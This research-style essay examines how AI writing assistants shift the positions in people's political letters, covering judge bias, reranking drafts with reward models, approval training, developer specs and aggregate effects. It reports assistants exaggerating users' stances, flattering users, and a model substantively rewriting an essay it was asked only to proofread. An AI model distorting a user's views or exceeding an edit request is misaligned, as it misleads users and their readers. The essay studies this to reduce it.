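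A common precaution is to use a judge from a different developer. *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of bias about international conflicts, used a judge from a company whose models were not being tested, then repeated the scoring with a second judge. Using a different developer's judge guards against judges favoring their own company's models, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports some do. It may not help with a taste that all the models share. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which five models chose between human and AI descriptions of the same products. Every model chose GPT-4's descriptions at least 77 percent of the time, while people chose them 36 percent of the time, but the models showed no detectable extra preference for their own writing.

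Adding more judges helps less than one would expect, because they make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which gives:

effective number of judges = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2

The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent.

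An office should also remove names and parties from the letters. Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024), in *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, gave models the same statements about immigration with different Austrian party labels. Adding the far-right party's name made the models 17.2 percentage points more likely to call a statement negative. These were older models, but the labels are easy to hide.

The office can also check the judge with style-matched pairs. A model rewrites both assisted and unaided letters in one plain style, people confirm that the positions are unchanged, and the office sees whether the judge still scores the two groups differently. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tried this with a small Llama model that favored its own answers by 18.7 percentage points relative to other judges. Rewriting both sets of answers in the same style reduced the gap to 7.2 points.

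The most important check is to have people score a random sample of the letters. The office should compare the judge's scores with the human scores separately for assisted and unaided letters, because the judge may make different errors on each. Suppose 40 percent of the letters in each group demand immediate passage of a bill. The judge correctly flags 90 percent of these demands in the polished, assisted letters but only 70 percent in the unaided ones, and it wrongly flags 10 percent of the other letters.

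| Estimate | Assisted letters | Unaided letters | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| True share | 40% | 40% | 0 |
| Judge's raw count | 42% | 34% | 8 points |
| Corrected with one average sensitivity of 80% | 46% | 34% | 11 points |
| Corrected with each group's own sensitivity | 40% | 40% | 0 |

Both corrections use the Rogan-Gladen formula, but using the same sensitivity for both groups makes the false difference larger. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this mistake can even reverse a result. In a test on biology questions, a shared correction produced a confident result in favor of the model that had done worse.

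Once an office has paid people to score a sample, an AI judge may add little. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.626 between the average scores of three AI judges and people's ratings of political stance. Suppose an office's judge does equally well, its scores vary as much as people's do, and the office corrects the judge's average for each group by the average gap between the judge's scores and people's. People would still have to score about 360 letters per group to detect a 4.5-point shift, compared with 484 without the judge. The office would also need many more letters for the judge to score.

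In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) give another reason to rely on people for the main result. They used 18 models to redo the labeling from 21 social science studies, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the labels. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions in about 31 percent of cases. By choosing among models and rewording the instructions, a researcher could produce a false positive for 94.4 percent of the hypotheses with no real effect. An office that does use a model as a judge should therefore commit to the model and the instructions before it sees any results.

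### Private drafts and consent

A log of suggestions and keystrokes records much that the writer never meant anyone to see. It may include a member's undecided position on a bill, a remark that an aide deleted, or the medical history of a constituent who asked for help. The constituent has not agreed to take part in the study, so the office should exclude such casework.

Aides may find it hard to refuse a study that their employer is running. An outside research team could ask for their consent, hold the logs and give the office only group averages, so that no supervisor learns who declined or whose letters shifted most. A supervisor could still identify people from the averages of a small team, so the researchers should set a minimum group size. They should ask for consent before assigning anyone to a condition. If they asked afterwards, people assigned to work without the assistant might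 refuse more often, and the groups would no longer be comparable.

The researchers should tell aides exactly what the software records, who can read it and when they will delete it. They can wait until the end to explain which kind of shift they were looking for, as long as they say at the start that they are withholding something. People who know they are being recorded may edit more carefully than usual, so the study may underestimate how much the assistant steers people in everyday use. Secret logging would avoid this problem, but it would take away the aides' choice and could damage their trust in the office.

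Collecting less also reduces the risk. Software on the office's own computers could compare each suggestion with the finished letter, save the topic labels and the amount of matching text, and then delete the draft, but nobody could later correct a faulty label or test a new measure. As a compromise, the research team could hold the full text for a few months and delete it after the main analysis. The office should get legal advice before it creates the logs, because a public body's records may be open to information requests or subpoenas.

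Scoring creates its own privacy problem because it requires showing the letters to more people or companies. Human readers can work from letters the office has already made public, or from letters that aides write for the study about invented bills. A commercial detector or AI judge receives a copy of every letter it scores, so using judges from several developers creates more copies. An office could instead run an open model on its own machines, but models small enough for ordinary office hardware are the kind that undercounted opposition to abortion in Kotte's test.

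## What the results imply for building assistants

An office that finds its assistant exaggerating can ask staff to take more care or look for a better assistant. Asking for more care looks unpromising, since warnings and disclaimers had little effect in the experiments. Developers can change how the model writes and how the software presents its drafts, though researchers have tested only a few of these changes to see whether they reduce steering.

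### Choosing a milder draft

Röttger and colleagues tested two changes to the model in another experiment from December 2025 to January 2026, with 769 new writers and 2,543 readers. They focused on extremity because the earlier effect was large and most writers objected to it. The writers again rated three propositions, listed their reasons in bullet points and wrote their own paragraphs, and the models always worked from the bullet points. For one proposition the model wrote as usual, for another it received an extra instruction, and for the third a program chose among several drafts. Each writer went through these conditions in random order.

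The extra 113-word instruction told the model that AI assistance makes writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. Without the instruction, drafts made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme than their own paragraphs did. With it, the gap was 6.2 points, a reduction that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Even if the improvement was real, more than four-fifths of the exaggeration remained. The models dated from mid-2025, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

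The other method, reranking, relies on reward models, which predict how people would score a text. Developers train them on texts that people have already scored and use them when there are too many texts for people to read. Röttger's team built two by training GPT-4.1 further on ratings from their first experiment. One used a finished paragraph to predict where readers would place its writer on the issue, from 0 to 100. The other used only a person's bullet points to predict where readers would place the paragraph that person would write unaided. This second prediction provides a baseline for people who have not written their own paragraph, which includes most users of an assistant.

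For each set of bullet points, the model wrote ten drafts in two batches of five. The program then calculated how much more extreme each draft would seem than the writer's own paragraph:

d = |predicted stance of the draft − 50| − |predicted stance of the writer's own paragraph − 50|

A draft that seemed more extreme received a penalty of 0.688 × d, and one that seemed more moderate received 0.448 × |d|. The weights reflect how many of the earlier writers objected to each kind of change. The writer then saw the draft with the smallest penalty. The table shows four invented drafts for a bill's supporter whose own paragraph would score 65.

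| Draft | Predicted stance | Distance from 50 | d | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 74 | 24 | 9 | 6.2 |
| B | 68 | 18 | 3 | 2.1 |
| C | 60 | 10 | −5 | 2.2 |
| D | 35 | 15 | 0 | 0 |

Of the first three drafts, the program would choose B. But draft D would beat them all even though it opposes the bill, because 35 and 65 are equally far from the middle. A model working from a person's reasons should rarely switch sides this completely. The flaw matters more for people near 50, where a few points separate mild support from mild opposition. Comparing the two predicted stances directly would fix this flaw.

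Reranking cut the exaggeration by 54.6 percent, from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers liked the drafts less. They strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 58.9 percent of cases when the model wrote as usual and in 48.8 percent with reranking. Some of the remaining cases were ties, so the lower figure does not show that most writers preferred their own text to the reranked draft.

The reward models were less reliable for individuals than for the group. On texts held back from training, predictions from finished paragraphs were off by an average of 6.2 points, and predictions from bullet points by 9.3. Such errors partly cancel across hundreds of writers, but the models could not reliably detect a 7-point exaggeration in a single letter. They are therefore better suited to choosing among drafts before the user sees them than to telling a senator that her letter overstates her view.

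### Why writers liked the milder drafts less

The program considered only extremity, but its choices also changed other impressions. Reranking reduced the AI's gains in perceived confidence by 27.3 percent, in clarity by 26.9 percent and in knowledge by 16.7 percent. Writers had said they found such gains acceptable, so losing part of them probably explains much of the drop in preference.

The side effects arise because readers infer several qualities from the same words. Someone who reads "this must end now" may conclude both that the writer holds a strong view and that the writer is sure of it. Readers' ratings of extremity therefore tend to rise and fall with their ratings of confidence and clarity and, more weakly, of knowledge (a correlation of 0.28). Selecting drafts for one quality also selects for qualities correlated with it. If extremity and confidence correlate at 0.60 among the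 available drafts, a draft one standard deviation milder than average will typically seem 0.6 standard deviations less confident. Röttger and colleagues found that, among the other qualities they measured, reranking reduced the AI's effect more on those more closely correlated with extremity (r = 0.72).

These correlations describe the paragraphs that people and current models write, and do not prove that a moderate paragraph has to be vague. "I support this bill because of court costs, but I worry about repeat offenders" is both moderate and clear. Reranking can choose such a draft only if the model has written one. A developer could train the model to write this way, or have the program reject drafts that lose clarity. Röttger and colleagues tested neither approach, and they doubt that developers can fully avoid the trade-off.

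The drop in preference may also have other causes. Writing drafts five at a time may have made them worse, which researchers could check by showing some writers a random draft from the same ten. The choice of baseline could also matter. The program was designed to match the impression that the writer's own paragraph would have made, so if that paragraph understated her view, the chosen draft would too, and she would have good reason to reject it. Matching her numerical rating instead might avoid this.

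### When developers train for approval

Developers also use reward models to train the assistants. Raters say which of several answers they prefer, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the assistant until its answers score highly. Röttger and colleagues consider this training the most likely source of the distortions they measured.

The reranking experiment shows how developers could select for steering without anyone intending it. Suppose a developer offers users both the ordinary and the reranked version, and keeps the one whose drafts users more often prefer to their own writing. The developer will keep the ordinary version, which exaggerates more than twice as much as the reranked one. If the developer chooses each new model the same way, it will favor steering every time, although most users say they do not want to seem more extreme.

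Raters may be even less able than users to notice the problem. A rater comparing two responses to "write a letter supporting the bail bill" cannot tell which is more faithful to the person's views, because the request does not say how strongly the person supports the bill or why. The rater can judge only which letter is better written, and may well prefer the firmer one.

This explanation is plausible but unproven, because Röttger's team did not vary how developers had trained the models. A developer could test it by giving the same notes to versions of one model saved before and after training on ratings. If the earlier version exaggerated just as much, the cause would be something else, perhaps the opinion articles the model learned to write from.

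If approval is the cause, a developer could keep training for it but subtract a penalty for misstating the user's position:

reward = approval − λ × |stance of the draft − stance of the user|

λ (lambda) sets how many points of approval the developer will give up for each point of fidelity. Suppose an overstated draft has an approval score of 70 and misses the user's stance by 8 points, while a faithful one has an approval score of 62 and misses by 1. The overstated draft scores higher when λ is 0, by 70 to 62, but the faithful one scores higher when λ is 2, by 60 to 54. The developer would need to know the user's stance during training, so raters would have to work with requests from people who had already recorded their views.

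In the reranking experiment, preference fell by about 2.5 percentage points for each point of exaggeration removed. Röttger and colleagues expect developers to have little incentive to accept such a loss. Large customers could change this. A legislature that buys thousands of licenses could make fidelity a condition of the contract and test it with its staff's letters.

The public might even benefit from users preferring the AI's drafts less often. If everyone who did not strictly prefer the AI's draft sent their own paragraph instead, the average exaggeration across all texts sent would be about 4.4 points with ordinary drafts (0.589 × 7.4) and 1.7 points with reranked ones (0.488 × 3.4). But dissatisfied users might switch to a rival assistant that does nothing to limit exaggeration.

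### Changing what the writer sees

Other remedies change the software around the model rather than the model itself. Researchers have proposed several, but there is little direct evidence on whether they reduce steering.

An assistant could ask for the user's position, reasons and doubts before drafting, much as Ward Hussey questioned congressional staff. This is unlikely to be enough by itself, because the writers in Röttger's experiments had set out their views before they saw a draft and still approved exaggerated text. The user's answers are more useful as a record for checking the draft. If a user had rated her support at 60 and the draft said "this must end now", the assistant could point to that sentence and ask whether she meant it.

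When an assistant revises a finished text, it could list changes of claim separately from changes of wording. In the student essays about self-driving cars, replacing "is cool" with "sounds appealing" would be a change of wording, while removing "perhaps" from a conclusion would be a change of claim. The writer could accept all the wording changes at once and decide on the others individually. The chatbot in an editor called InkSync does part of this by placing each proposed change in the document as a separate edit. *Beyond the Chat* (2023) compared this interface with five other versions on an email task, with 29 to 35 people using each version. That task does not show whether writers would notice a change in their own political position. Sorting the edits would probably take another language model, which could misclassify an inserted "likely" as a change of wording.

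Marking AI-written words is easier, but it does not show whose position they express. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) proposes lasting marks on AI-written passages and a running figure for the AI's share of the draft. It also proposes a "rephrase in my voice" button for writers who like an idea but not its phrasing. The button could make the text sound more authentic, but it would automate the last stage of reactive writing, in which people make the assistant's idea their own. It would also leave researchers less of the AI's wording to trace.

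Bhat and colleagues suggest offering several options, with cues showing how each would change the surrounding text, because a single polished suggestion feels like the default. This could backfire if writers pick the most forceful draft. Suppose an assistant offers five drafts whose extremity has a standard deviation of 5 points, and the correlation between extremity and how much a writer likes a draft is 0.3. The best-liked of the five is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean in liking, so on average it will be about 1.7 points (0.3 × 1.16 × 5) more extreme than a draft chosen at random. Labeling the drafts "mild support" and "strong support" might prevent this by having writers choose explicitly how strongly to commit.

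Bhat and colleagues also propose moving some suggestions away from the cursor. An assistant would complete a sentence in place only when the writer's direction was already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or position would appear less often, in a sidebar that writers could consult when they chose. The interruptions that writers described in interviews support this idea, as does the weaker effect of Williams-Ceci's fixed list of arguments, though both studies used slanted assistants. An experiment could show the same suggestions at the cursor to half the writers and in a sidebar to the rest, then compare their topics and positions.

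### What developers' rules cover

In *Claude's Constitution*, the main statement of Anthropic's intentions for its models, Askell and Carlsmith write that a user who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably does not want radical changes, so substantive edits to the content would interpret the request too liberally. By that standard, the Claude model that reversed a student's reasoning during a grammar edit made a mistake. They acknowledge that Claude's behavior may not always match the document's ideals.

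The rule is less clear when the assistant writes the whole draft, because there is no earlier content to preserve. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to avoid conveying beliefs with more or less confidence than it has, but this covers only what Claude asserts on its own behalf. They classify a persuasive essay written at a user's request as a "performative assertion," which both Claude and the user understand is not Claude's own view. A letter that makes a hesitant voter sound certain would therefore not break the rule on confidence, because the certainty is supposedly the voter's. The passages on working out what the user wants and respecting her right to reach her own conclusions are more relevant. Askell and Carlsmith also note that Claude talks with so many people that nudging them toward its views could affect society far more than one person could, and they warn against a "homogenization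 of views."

OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions well enough to use good judgment on points the instructions don't cover. A one-line request for a letter leaves much to that judgment. The revision puts "faithfulness to human intent" first among five values. It also adds guidance on using past conversations and memories to understand what a person wants, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

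Someone who asks for a draft may have aims that conflict. A voter who requests a letter to her senator may want to persuade the senator, state her own view, or both. A forceful letter helps her persuade but may misstate her view. Memories could help the assistant judge how strongly she feels, but they could also lead it to express an opinion she has since abandoned. Worked examples of such conflicts would help the assistant more than a general value. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a related complaint about the revision as a whole, saying that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases.

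### Even-handed answers and faithful drafts

An assistant that treats political sides equally may still steer its users. A developer could test for equal treatment by asking the model for the case for and against a bail bill, and checking that the two answers are equally long, well argued and respectful. This test is useful, but an assistant can pass it and still misstate the views of nearly everyone who uses it.

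Suppose an assistant pushes every draft 10 points away from the middle. A supporter at 65 gets a letter that reads as 75, and an opponent at 35 gets one that reads as 25. Comparing the two sides would find no bias, because the letters are equally forceful and still average 50, but both writers have signed something more extreme than they believe. Such a comparison can also miss a topic shift. The assistant might make an excellent case for each side but give every supporter the same reasons, whatever their own were.

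A model that leans to one side on open questions may still reproduce a user's position accurately when she supplies detailed notes. Fixed-input tests check this accuracy directly. If developers published the results for each new model, broken down by the side, strength and topic of the user's position, an office could see, for example, that a model represents firm supporters accurately but makes doubtful ones sound like advocates.

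### Is fidelity the right goal?

One reason for assistants to stay faithful to their users' views is that people who sign a letter take responsibility for it, and others may hold them to it. A legislator who has demanded a bill's immediate passage will find it awkward to negotiate over the details, even if the assistant chose the wording. Fidelity also matters to readers. A congressional office learns from its mail how many voters care about an issue and how strongly. If assistants make mild and passionate supporters sound alike, the office can no longer tell how strongly they care. Röttger and colleagues similarly expect polished text to become a weaker sign of a writer's knowledge or competence, and suggest that employers may already distrust written applications for this reason.

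There is also a case for letting assistants improve on what people would have written, because how well people argue has little to do with the merits of their views. The AI raised readers' impressions most for the writers whose own paragraphs had made the weakest impression, and some researchers see such leveling as a gain for equality. An assistant that stayed faithful to a clumsy paragraph would preserve the writer's disadvantage. This is a good reason to improve the prose but a weaker one to strengthen the position, since poor writers have as much right as good ones to sound undecided. Readers' impressions are correlated, however, which makes it hard to improve the prose without strengthening the position. People with less access to AI would also miss the benefit, so the leveling might not reach those who need it most.

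A more serious objection is that an assistant that prioritizes fidelity would repeat its user's mistakes. If a voter wrongly believes that a neighboring state abolished cash bail and saw crime double, a faithful assistant would repeat the claim in her letter to her senator. It would also flatter her by returning her opinion in better prose, which could make a weak argument look stronger to her than it is. Monique Priestley's worry about chatbots that validate whatever their users think applies fully here.

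Developers already treat some of this as a fault. Askell and Carlsmith want Claude to point out things people may not want to hear instead of offering "empty validation." In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). In October, it updated free users' version of GPT-6 to reduce overly flattering language (Releasebot, *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, 2026). But less flattery in conversation does not guarantee more faithful drafts, because an assistant could stop praising a user's ideas and still make her letter sound more certain than she is.

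Fidelity and correction conflict only if both have to happen inside the draft. The assistant could write the letter the voter asked for and tell her separately that the crime figure is wrong. She could then decide whether to remove the claim, check it or leave it in before signing. Askell and Carlsmith give a similar rule for programming, where Claude should point out other bugs it notices but not necessarily fix them. An assistant might reasonably refuse to write a claim it knows to be false, but it should then say so rather than quietly substitute another argument.

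Open objections can also change people's minds. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) had 83 people discuss an issue with a chatbot that always opposed their view, always reinforced it or gave both sides. Of the 27 people whose chatbot opposed them, 16 changed their opinion (59 percent), compared with nine of 29 in the balanced group (31 percent) and nine of 27 in the reinforcing group (33 percent). Only the difference between the opposed and balanced groups was statistically significant. The groups were small, and about a third of people changed their opinion without constant opposition, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But the result fits Velez and colleagues' finding that an openly persuasive conversation moved people much more than covert remarks did.

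Raising objections with the user instead of writing them into the draft will therefore not eliminate steering, and may shift the user's attitude more. Its advantage is that the letter still matches the writer's opinion. A voter who supports the bill less after hearing that released defendants sometimes miss court can ask for a milder letter. She also knows what changed her mind and can look for a counterargument. If the assistant had softened the letter without telling her, she might have signed a view she did not hold.

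The assistant still has to choose which objections to raise, and it could steer people by challenging supporters of a bill more often than opponents. A developer could check for this by submitting matched requests from both sides and counting the objections. The assistant would also have less influence if it corrected factual errors unprompted but offered counterarguments only when the user asked for them, although people who most need to hear an objection may be the least likely to ask for one.

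### One assistant and many letters

Small shifts matter more when they all come from the same assistant. Suppose 100 offices each employ their own ghostwriter, and each ghostwriter shifts the office's letters by a random amount toward or away from a bill. If the shifts are independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 5 points, the average shift across the offices has a standard deviation of:

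5 / √100 = 0.5 points

If 100 offices each use an independent ghostwriter, most of the ghostwriters' quirks cancel, and the average shift in support has a standard deviation of 0.5 points. If all 100 use one assistant that adds 5 points of support, the average shift is 5 points, ten times that standard deviation. With 10,000 offices, the standard deviation for independent ghostwriters falls to 0.05 points, while the shared assistant still shifts the average by 5.

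The difference is even larger when readers look only for strong letters. Suppose the scores of unaided letters follow a bell curve with an average of 65 and a standard deviation of 15, and a senator's staff pick out letters that score above 80. About 16 percent of unaided letters qualify. Independent ghostwriters raise this to about 17 percent because they spread the scores out slightly. The shared assistant raises it to about 25 percent, so the senator sees about 50 percent more strong supporters, although nobody's opinion has changed.

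An assistant's tendency to exaggerate also does not average out across its users. If it makes everyone seem 4.5 points more extreme, the gap between supporters and opponents widens by 9 points. With many different ghostwriters, those who understate would offset those who exaggerate.

Röttger and colleagues found no quality on which two of their three models significantly distorted readers' impressions in opposite directions. Letters divided among those models would therefore still shift the same way, and choosing a different company's assistant would give a writer little protection. Competition between assistants would help if their biases were independent. With three equally popular assistants whose shifts each had a standard deviation of 5 points, the average shift would then have a standard deviation of 5 / √3, or 2.9.

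A shared assistant is easier to correct than 100 ghostwriters because one update reaches every user. But an update can also spread a new error to all of them at once, which is a good reason to test each new version on a fixed set of positions before release and compare how it shifts them with how the previous version did.
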